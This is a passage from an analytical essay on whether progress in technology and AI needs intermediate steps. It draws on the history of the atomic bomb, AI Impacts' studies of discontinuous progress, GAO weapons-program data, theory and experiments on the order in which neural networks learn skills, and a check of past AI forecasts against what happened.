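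The Soviet Union later built a plutonium bomb in fewer steps. It started a small reactor in December 1946 and a full production reactor in 1948, without an intermediate reactor like X-10, and tested a bomb in 1949. Soviet physicists had a published American account of the project and detailed reports from spies. Like Blériot, they skipped a stage that somebody else had already been through.

The Americans tested the implosion bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 because they weren't sure it would work. Three weeks later they dropped the uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima without testing one first. They skipped a full test because uranium-235 has very little spontaneous fission, the gun was simple, and there was only enough uranium for one bomb. Engineers had also fired the gun with ordinary uranium, which can't produce a nuclear explosion. South Africa later built six uranium gun bombs and apparently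 never tested one. The value of a full test depended on how well people already understood the design.

### Steps in knowledge and steps in performance

Measured by explosive power, the atomic bomb appears to have skipped a huge stage of development. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 4,500 times its own weight in TNT. Earlier explosives released between about one and three times theirs. The research group AI Impacts studies past technologies for clues about how suddenly AI might improve. In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, it estimates that the bomb amounted to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

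Physicists had built up their understanding in stages, but the stages don't appear on this graph because neither Fermi's reactor nor a gram of plutonium from X-10 was an explosive. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) suggests that there was nothing in the middle because nuclear reactions release about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with a wide gap between the strongest chemical energy source and the weakest nuclear one. Even a bomb a thousand times weaker than the Nagasaki bomb would have released as much energy as about 4.5 times its weight in TNT, which would have been a record for its weight.

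The size of the jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. In 1946 the same energy from an atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of the cost of developing it. These figures are rough, because the $16,800 relies on an anecdote about the price of a bomb and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. But they suggest that Christiano may have conceded too much when he accepted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to gradual progress, since his argument is mainly about economic value. However, governments at war wanted a bomb that one aircraft could carry, and they didn't judge it only by the price of its energy.

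### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in many other technologies. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about 90 suggestions from readers, friends, social media and a prize offer, and searched online for graphs with abrupt changes. They then chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps and had usable data.

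They expressed the size of a jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly progress − years since the last value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. The subtraction means that a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend doesn't count as jumping. For trends that grew by a steady percentage, the researchers used that percentage to work out how long the gain would have taken.

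AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas.

| | Jumps of more than 10 years | Jumps of more than 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Jumps that clearly broke an established trend | 20 | 14 |

The 14 large, clear jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends. They came from ten events, because one event can affect several trends. These include the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the George Washington Bridge, whose record span helped mislead later designers.

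One of the ten was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, a jump of 351 years in the speed at which people could cross the ocean. But AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in the airspeed record between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years before 1919, but these intermediate stages didn't show up in the Atlantic record because no aeroplane could yet fly far enough to cross.

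Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, which are usually only part of what people want. Only two were in the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. This fits Christiano's view that people make steady progress on things they are trying hard to improve, although six trends are not many. Neither of the AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition around 2012, contained a jump of more than ten years.

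The researchers deliberately looked for jumps, so they describe their rates as a loose upper bound for similar trends. They also had to judge what the earlier trend was. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was a jump of about 400 years if ship size had been growing by a steady percentage. If growth had already been speeding up in the way Royal Navy records suggest, the jump was only 11 or 13 years. Missing records can also create apparent jumps. Two early cotton gins appear to be jumps of more than 1,000 years, but this may be because little is known about earlier machines.

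Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look larger in slow-moving fields. Doubling a quantity counts as about 70 years of progress if it had been growing by 1% a year, and about 690 years if it had been growing by 0.1%. Some of the most impressive figures may therefore reflect slow earlier progress more than how much the new invention achieved.

A jump in performance doesn't show that people skipped stages in learning how to achieve it, as the bomb illustrates. Competition can also make progress smooth, so a smooth trend doesn't show that every stage was necessary. The study does give a reason not to rely on a single measure of performance for warning.

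### Starting before the technology is ready

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has better data on what happens when projects begin before their technology is ready. It uses technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that originated at NASA. Level 1 means someone has observed the basic principles, and level 9 means the technology has worked in actual use. GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. It accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in space is hard.

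GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) and a 2007 GAO assessment compare weapons programs that began with mature technology with those that began with immature technology. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compares 21 programs by whether they followed three other practices.

| Report | Practice | What grew | Growth with the practice | Growth without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
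| 2006 | Start with mature technology | Research and development cost | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| 2007 | Start with mature technology | Cost | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| 2020 | Review the whole design before development | Cost per unit | −13.1% | 33.6% |
| 2020 | Finish 90% of drawings by the critical design review | Cost per unit | −5.5% | 45.1% |
| 2020 | Test a full prototype by the critical design review | Schedule | 13.3% | 43.2% |

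The prototype test is the closest of these to building a lesser version first. The 2020 table lists only practices with statistically significant differences, and starting with mature technology isn't among them. It may still have had an effect, because a real difference can easily fail to reach significance with so few programs.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives the latest figures, for a fast-track process meant to produce results within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technology, some at level 3 or 4. Seven of the eight such programs still on the fast track have technology that isn't ready. A program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber is now expected to take 14 years from its start on the fast track to its first usable capability. GAO's contrasting example is the F-15EX fighter, which started with all its critical technologies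 at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years.

The obvious objection is that harder programs also tend to have less mature technology. The F-15EX is a new version of a fighter that first flew in 1972, so it would probably have gone more smoothly than a new hypersonic missile however the two were managed. To see how much this could matter, suppose that costs grow by 35% in hard programs and 5% in easy ones, whatever the state of their technology. If 80% of hard programs but only 20% of easy ones start with immature technology, and there are equal numbers of each, the average growth is

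- 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 5% = 29% for programs with immature technology;
- 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 5% = 11% for programs with mature technology.

The gap is 18 percentage points, even though starting with immature technology did no harm in this example. A fairer comparison would match equally ambitious programs.

Growth is also measured against an original estimate, so it isn't the same as total cost. When a program waits for mature technology, someone else pays for the research, and that money and time don't count as growth. Waiting may still be wise, because problems are cheaper to discover before hundreds of people are working on the final design. But GAO's figures don't show whether the whole effort, including the earlier research, took less time or money.

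Readiness levels also depend partly on judgement. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) describes an army missile program whose office gave some technologies lower maturity ratings than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials weren't certain why, but thought the contractors might have used a looser definition of maturity. If people rate a technology more harshly after a program runs into trouble, the link between immaturity and delay will look stronger than it is.

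GAO recommended that fast-track programs either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Defense Department agreed. This advice supports testing the difficult parts before committing to a full design. It doesn't require building a series of complete but less ambitious weapons first, because engineers can often bring a technology to technology readiness level 7 with a prototype on a test range.

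### The projects that history leaves out

Historians write about the Wrights and the Manhattan Project because they succeeded. Many people who tried to reach a goal without intermediate steps must have failed in private. Langley's failure is well known because he had public money, reporters were watching, and the Wrights succeeded so soon afterwards. The Soviet Union hid the failure of its N1 moon rocket for about 20 years.

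This can make shortcuts look much safer than they are. Suppose 100 teams try a shortcut and ten succeed, while another 100 work in stages and 30 succeed. If historians record 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, the shortcut appears to work in 67% of the recorded cases and the staged approach in 89%. Working in stages tripled the chance of success, but in the records the increase appears to be only about a third.

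The records are also biased in the other direction, because they rarely show which steps were unnecessary. A team that succeeds after ten steps has little reason to try again with nine. Its members may also remember every step as essential, since each one took effort and taught them something. The best evidence about unnecessary steps comes from rivals and successors who left some out, such as Blériot and the Soviet physicists, but they had usually learned from the first team.

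The first problem affects GAO's data less, because the office chooses programs by cost and stage of development, regardless of how famous they are. Its 2026 assessment includes little-known failures, such as a satellite control system that the Air Force wanted to cancel after 13 years and more than $7 billion. But the sample still leaves out every idea that never got the funding to become a major program.

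## Whether neural networks learn skills in a fixed order

Researchers can repeat a removal test on a neural network as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project without the X-10 reactor to see what happens. For some artificial tasks, they can also prove that ordinary networks must learn the parts before the whole.

### The staircase

In these artificial tasks, each example is a list of inputs, each randomly set to +1 or −1. The network has to predict a number that depends on only a few of the inputs, without being told which ones. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts every connection in whichever direction slightly reduces the error, so it can make progress only when small adjustments improve the predictions.

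Suppose the right answer is the product x₁x₂x₃. A network that has picked out x₁ and x₂ still can't predict the answer better than chance, because x₃ makes the product +1 or −1 equally often. If two simpler terms are added, making the answer x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can partly predict it from x₁ and x₂. The table shows the average answer among examples where certain inputs are +1.

| Inputs that are +1 | Average of x₁x₂x₃ | Average of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
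| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 3 |

With the longer formula, x₁ is informative by itself. Using x₂ helps only a network that already uses x₁, and using x₃ helps only a network that already uses x₁ and x₂.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, called a formula a staircase if every product of two or more inputs contains another product from the formula with one fewer input. They trained the same five-layer network on two targets with 30 inputs each. It learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, learning the shorter products before the longer ones. When the target was only the product of the same ten inputs, the network learned nothing useful.

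The gap is probably so wide because of the number of possibilities. If ten inputs out of 100 matter, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten, and a search that has to get all ten right at once might have to try every set. A search that can confirm one input at a time needs at most 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 checks. Gradient descent doesn't work through a list like this, but it benefits in a similar way. Simon's faulty safe gave the burglar the same kind of help, but its dials clicked in any order, whereas each input on a staircase can be confirmed only after the ones before it.

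Other formulas are less strict about the order. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied two-layer networks that get a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. They proved that such a network can learn a formula only if there is some order of its products in which each one adds at most one new input. Apart from rare special cases, meeting this condition is also enough. Three formulas that meet it match the three claims about stages:

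- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has to come in one order, so the fixed-order claim is true.
- x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ requires both x₁ and x₂ before x₃, but they can come in either order. The named-steps claim is true and the fixed-order claim is false.
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ still meets the condition if we delete any one of the single inputs, but not if we delete two. Only the some-steps claim is true.

The mathematics therefore doesn't favour any of the three claims in general. Which one is true depends on the goal.

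### How much a missing step costs

A missing step usually makes learning slower rather than impossible. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measured the size of the gaps with a quantity called the leap. It is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to find at once, if it takes the products in the best possible order:

Leap(f) = min over orders of maxᵢ |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|,

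where Sᵢ is the set of inputs in the i-th product. For example, the products in x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ add one, two and four new inputs, so the leap is 4.

With d inputs and a leap of L, they expect training to take roughly d^(L−1) steps, or d steps if L is 1. For a function that is the product of ten inputs out of 100, the estimate is 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, steps. If the function also includes the product of five of those ten inputs as a term, the leap falls to 5 and the estimate to 10⁸. With a full staircase, where L is 1, it is about 100. These estimates leave out constant factors, so they are useful mainly for comparison.

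One midpoint therefore makes training about ten billion times faster. But any five of the ten inputs would work equally well, so there are 252 possible midpoints. Someone who watched only one network learn might wrongly conclude that its particular midpoint was essential.

In one of their experiments, a network with 100 inputs learned a sum of four products, which contained one, five, nine and 14 inputs. It learned the products one at a time, making little progress for a long period before each. Arthur saw the same pattern in his simulated inventions.

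A network also needs enough layers to build on what it has learned. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, July 2026) proves this. Its main example is a function that multiplies inputs in pairs, then multiplies pairs of those products, and so on, and adds up the products from every level. With 1,024 inputs there are ten levels, starting with 512 products of two, then 256 of four, and ending with one product of all 1,024. An 11-layer network can learn this function efficiently by building each level from the one below. If the number of layers stays fixed while the number of inputs grows, the network eventually can't even approximate the function. This is component dependence, although the 512 products of two can be learned in any order.

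All these proofs assume that the inputs are random and independent, which words in a sentence are not. Several also rely on unusual training. The 2021 proof covers a sparsely connected network trained one neuron at a time, though the experiment used a more standard network and ordinary gradient descent. Ren and colleagues train one layer at a time and leave training all layers together for future work. The 2023 paper proves its conjectured formula only for certain functions and two-layer networks.

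The need for steps also depends on the learning method. A computer can find which inputs make up a product by treating each example as an equation and solving the equations together. With 100 inputs and no errors in the data, slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough, whether the product uses ten inputs or 50. Abbe and colleagues describe a staircase with its lower steps missing, which they suspect ordinary networks can't learn. If the top step uses every input, though, a different method can start there and work down. The need for steps in these tasks comes from training ordinary networks by gradient descent, which limits how far the results apply to other kinds of AI, but nearly all leading systems learn by some form of gradient descent.

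### The same order without dependence

Networks also learn simple things before complicated ones even when the simple things don't help them learn the complicated ones. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) trained a network to separate two groups of data. The groups differed in their averages, in how pairs of inputs varied together, and in a subtler pattern among more than two inputs. The network learned these differences in that order.

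They found that the network took more than a million steps to start learning the subtle pattern when it was unrelated to the pairwise one, but about 10,000 when the two were correlated. They also proved that, for a single artificial neuron with d inputs, this correlation reduces the number of examples needed from about d³ to about d log² d. With 128 inputs, that is a drop from about two million to 3,000, ignoring constant factors.

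The skills appeared in the same order in both versions, but the earlier skill helped with the later one only in the second version. The order alone was therefore not enough to tell whether the earlier skill helped.

Differences in how often skills appear in training can also produce an order. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) deals with skills that don't depend on each other but appear at very different rates. Networks learn them in stages, because the connections that help with a common skill change much faster than those that help with a rare one. Simple addition appears far more often than long division in a language model's training data, so the model would probably learn addition first even if long division didn't require it.

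### The order that language models follow

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether pretraining follows what they call an implicit curriculum, in which skills appear in a stable order and combinations come after their parts. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or giving the plural of a word, and 38 composite tasks that chained simple ones together. For example, a composite task might require a model to turn "run" into "RUNNING" by changing the ending and capitalizing every letter.

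The researchers gave the tasks to saved copies of ten language models from different points in training. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers counted a skill as emerged when a model first passed a fixed score, usually 80%. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, then plurals and other word forms, then translation, and finally harder and composite tasks.

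The rank correlation between two models is 1 if they learn the tasks in exactly the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. Across all 45 pairs of models, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Amber was trained mostly on ordinary language and Crystal on much more computer code, yet their correlation was 0.87.

How similar the models' learning orders are depends on how emergence is defined. When Liu and colleagues counted a skill as emerging once a model reached a set share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They suggest this happened because a weak model can reach 80% of a very poor best score without being able to do the task. That seems right, and a fixed score is probably the better measure. But it may overstate the similarity, because they put all the tasks a model never mastered together at the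 end of its order. Failing the same tasks therefore makes two models' orders look more alike.

The results for composite tasks are less tidy:

| When the composite task emerged | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| No earlier than any of its parts | 54 |
| Before one of its parts | 19 |
| Before both of its parts | 3 |

The expected order held in 71% of the cases, counting ties. Ties were easy to get because the saved copies were about 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) apart.

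Arithmetic also partly explains the expected order. Suppose a model does a composite task in two steps and gets each step right 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole task right about 72% of the time, so it passes the 80% mark on both steps but not yet on the whole task. Any model that works this way will seem to learn the steps first.

In the 22 exceptions, a model could do the whole task before it could do one of the parts, so perhaps it wasn't working in steps. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that found language models doing composite tasks both in steps and directly. But the tests may not have been equally hard. All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involved finding a first letter. The example for that simple task is a whole sentence, while the examples for the composite tasks are single words, so a model might easily find the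 first letter of "hola" and still fail on a sentence.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how a composite task's score would rise during training. They used the learning curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. The prediction was off by about 11 percentage points on average when they used all the other tasks, and by about 24 when they used only the simple ones. When a model learned the simple skills was therefore a rather poor guide to when it could combine them.

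*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found a similar regularity in how models predict words. It covered more than 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. All the models went through the same phases, in which their predictions came to match the statistics of longer and longer runs of words. Up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level behaviour could be explained by how common a word is, which words usually come just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context.

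This is good evidence that the order isn't specific to the transformer. But all these models learned to predict written language, in which short phrases recur far more often than long ones, so frequency alone might explain much of the order. Together, the two studies show that different models taking the same general approach go through many of the same stages in a similar order. This gives some support to the fixed-order claim as a description of what happens, but it doesn't show that a model had to go through each stage to reach the next.

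### Training with and without the parts

To find out what a network needs, researchers have to change what it learns. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) did this with an artificial task that uses 64 random bits (0s and 1s) and four switches. Each switch stands for a different set of four bits. When one switch is on, the network has to determine whether that switch's set contains an odd or even number of 1s. When all four are on, it has to do the same for the 16 bits in the four sets combined.

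Of 40 networks that trained on the four small tasks and the large one, 27 learned the large one, while none of the 40 that trained only on the large task did. Each network could see up to two billion examples. The first group did better on the large task even though it made up only a fifth of their examples. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

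Thirteen networks failed even with the parts. The advantage also didn't come entirely from building one layer on another. Networks with only one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) have no earlier hidden layer to build on. They learned more slowly and less reliably, but 19 of 40 still succeeded.

This is strong evidence for the some-steps claim in this task. It is weaker evidence about named steps, because the experiment compared having all four parts with having none. If the theory of leaps applies here, a network that had learned any three of the parts would have only four bits left to find, which is no harder than learning one of the small tasks, so it could skip any one of the four parts.

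Michaud and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to train a narrow expert efficiently without teaching it a broader range of skills. But they call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large collection of text.

Experiments on language models have given more mixed results. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) drew an arrow from skill A to skill B if training on A reduced the data needed to learn B. Their method, Skill-It, uses these arrows and the model's current progress to choose what to train it on next. The table compares Skill-It with other training orders on four skills. The numbers measure error, so lower is better.

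| Skill | Random order | Easy examples first | Hard examples first | Skill-It |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifying answers | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.39 | 2.16 |
| Describing code in words | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Understanding questions | 1.97 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Detecting toxic language | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.06 | 3.13 |

Starting with hard examples gave very poor results for describing code but slightly better results than any other order for detecting toxic language. Starting with easy examples beat a random order on only one of the four skills. Skill-It beat a random order on three, mostly by a small margin. An arrow from one skill to another in this method means that the first makes the second easier to learn, not that the model needs the first. These results are consistent with the view that most dependencies between language skills are weak and that a model can usually learn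 a skill without the ideal preparation.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tried to block a skill instead of teaching it. They studied models that learn to fill in missing words. Early in training, parts of these models suddenly begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and the models' grammar improves soon afterwards. When the researchers penalised this pattern during training, the models' grammar suffered, which suggests that the pattern was a step in how these models learned grammar. But suppressing the pattern briefly and then allowing it produced a better model than never suppressing it. Even a useful step can come too early, perhaps because it crowds out something else the model should be learning. Penalties may also damage abilities other than the one researchers want to remove.

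### Habits that reinforcement learning needs

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to current practice. It used reinforcement learning to train two language models of about three billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

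The researchers thought the difference might come from four habits:

- checking results;
- backtracking, or giving up on an approach that isn't working;
- setting smaller goals along the way;
- working backwards from the target.

Qwen already did all of these more often than Llama before the reinforcement learning began. That matters because rewards can only strengthen something a model sometimes does. Gandhi and colleagues let the models make four attempts at each problem. If a useful habit appears in one attempt out of 1,000, at least one of the four attempts will include it about 0.4% of the time. If it appears in one out of ten, that rises to 34%, so training has far more to reward.

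Before the same reinforcement learning, they then showed Llama examples of worked problems that contained the habits, written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama did as well as Qwen or better. It did just as well when all the examples reached wrong answers, so it was learning the habits rather than the solutions. Examples padded to the same length with filler left it at 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. Examples with no reasoning made Qwen stop using the habits, and it learned less well.

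These results come close to showing that a specific capability is a necessary step, at least for large gains within 250 training steps. But every set of examples that taught particular habits included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether backtracking was essential or whether, say, checking alone would have been enough. Llama also improved, though less, without showing much sign of any of the habits.

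Llama learned the habits from Claude's examples, a little like Blériot, who had watched Wilbur Wright fly. In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave Llama extra pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits, and this also worked. Qwen had the habits from its original training. So even if the habits were necessary, models didn't have to acquire them in any particular way.

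### From small networks to leading systems

Rewards can't strengthen a habit that a model never shows, whatever the model's size. But a larger model does more things at least occasionally, so it should lack fewer habits. Gandhi and colleagues found some support for this in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which generally showed the habits more often than the small one. Backtracking was still rare, however, so size alone didn't make every habit common.

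The extreme results from artificial tasks probably carry over less well to real data, which is full of patterns that overlap with simpler ones. These can act as small steps. When Bardone and Goldt trained a network on a standard collection of small photographs, it improved smoothly, without the long plateaus that appeared when the patterns were unrelated. If leading systems learn like this, the some-steps claim could be true of them even though the steps are too small and numerous to list.

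Leading models also train on enormous and varied collections of text, so their data rarely contains a whole task without any of its parts, as it did for Michaud and colleagues' second group. This is more likely to happen when people rarely write the parts down. A finished scientific paper, for instance, leaves out most of the failed attempts and changes of plan that led to it. A model trained only on finished papers, however many, might lack the steps it needs to do research. This is speculative, and none of these experiments tested it.

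The results on composite tasks are the hardest to extend, because nobody knows the parts of a task like managing a company the way Liu and colleagues knew the parts of "RUNNING". Even though they knew the parts, their predictions became much worse when they used only the simple tasks. A list of component skills is likely to be a weaker guide to the abilities forecasters care about most.

Even if a model must learn skills in a fixed order during training, the public needn't see that order as a series of products, as with Byrnes's brain-like system. If a model lacks a necessary skill, developers may be able to add it quickly, as Gandhi and colleagues did with a set of worked examples. But they first had to work out which skill was missing, and they had a more successful model to compare with, which the developers of the most advanced system may not have.

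## Whether AI milestones came in the predicted order

Since the 1950s, people have written down the order in which they expected machines to gain abilities, often with their reasons. Because these predictions were made before the results were known, they allow a fair test that a history written afterward can't.

### Chess and general intelligence

Herbert Simon, who invented the parable of the two watchmakers, helped write an early chess program. In 1958 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. Douglas Hofstadter made a more definite prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He speculated that a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and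 preferred to talk about poetry.

Hofstadter thought a machine would need general intelligence to play world-class chess, because he assumed it would need whatever a human player needs. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. ChatGPT could talk about poetry but played chess badly, so the two abilities turned out to be largely separate in machines.

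### Cats, dogs and small children

The best-known predicted order today comes from Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He wrote in February 2023 that AI was nowhere near the level of a cat or a dog and would have to reach both before it reached human level. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes this post and gives his reasons, which are that a cat can remember things, understand the physical world, plan complicated actions and reason a little.

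LeCun argues that the largest language models must lack something conceptual rather than size, because they are less capable than a cat despite having roughly as many parameters as a cat's brain has connections. A cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in all. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the blog post, objects that a real connection between neurons is much more complicated than one parameter, so the models may still be effectively much smaller than a cat's brain. Some of his readers added that a cat uses much of its brain to see, hear and move, which would make the models' failure harder to explain by size.

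LeCun has since left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and started a company that builds "world models". A world model predicts the likely results of a system's possible actions, so the system can compare them and plan. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he complained in April that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions. In July, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said that no machine could do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that in September he told students in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

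Human-level AI may by definition need a cat's abilities, just as it may need memory, but developers don't necessarily have to build those abilities first. Evidence that current AI is worse than a cat at some things doesn't show that they do.

The roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner chose children instead of animals. In an essay from about 2018, Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, set AI researchers four goals:

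- the object recognition of a two-year-old, who knows that an odd-looking chair is a chair and can recognise any giraffe after seeing one drawing;
- the language understanding of a four-year-old, who can follow a conversation among several people and make sense of unfinished sentences;
- the dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks and safely pick up a cat;
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old, who knows that other people can believe things that aren't true.

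Brooks says that all four abilities are crucial for general intelligence, which is a named-steps claim. He doesn't say that machines must gain them in order, though the ages suggest a sequence. He also allows that machines may gain them in their own ways, as aeroplanes fly differently from birds.

Brooks set no tests because he thinks people would find ways to pass them without gaining the ability. He would instead let informed people judge a machine after spending a lot of time with it. This makes false successes less likely, but it also makes it hard to say when anyone has met a goal.

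Machines do not appear to have reached Brooks's goals in the order of the children's ages. In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 a set of written puzzles about false beliefs, and it solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. No robot had a six-year-old's manual dexterity at the time. But solving written puzzles is much narrower than what Brooks means by social understanding, so this is weak evidence that AI met the goal for the oldest children early.

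### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) allows a more systematic check. It reports a survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They were asked when 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

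Levermore (2023) judged which of these tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. Two companies later reported relevant results. OpenAI said in March 2023 that GPT-4 got the top grade on an American school history exam that includes essays. DeepSeek said in November 2025 that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in which the best student scored 90.

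| Task | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore |
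| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | Probably met in March 2023 | OpenAI |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | Met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | 2050 | Met by November 2025 | DeepSeek |

The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry about 28 years before a computer could match the best Putnam contestants. The Putnam milestone seems to have come first. Companies have shown robots folding clothes, but the robots are slow, and none seems to have matched a shop employee.

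Small differences between the forecasts don't mean much, because the answers depended on how the researchers phrased the question. When they asked for the year in which there would be a 50% chance that AI could write a top-40 song, the median answer was ten years away. When they asked for the chance that it could do so within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. A gap of 28 years is too large for the phrasing to explain.

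Levermore estimates that the experts expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done by early 2023, and he counted ten, so they predicted the overall pace well. To test the individual forecasts, he used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the task was done, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. When Levermore randomly swapped their forecasts between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks would come sooner.

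Another way to check the order is to pair each of the ten tasks that Levermore counted as met with each of the 22 he counted as unmet. Of these 220 pairs,

- the experts expected the met task first in 105;
- they expected the unmet task first in 57;
- they gave both tasks the same date in 58.

They therefore picked the right one in about 65% of the pairs in which they had a preference, compared with 50% for guessing. The 65% figure is rough, because some of Levermore's judgements are debatable. For instance, he decided that AI could not yet translate as well as an amateur who speaks both languages.

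Levermore concludes that AI progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. For games, the reason may be lack of interest more than difficulty. The experts thought AI would probably beat the best Angry Birds players by 2019, and Levermore found no sign that it had done so by 2023, but few well-funded laboratories were trying. A task can be feasible in the survey's sense for years before anyone attempts it, as making an hourglass probably was.

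Researchers' predictions changed more for some tasks than for others between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of only one year. A general expectation of faster progress would not explain why some dates moved later.

### Theorems before housework

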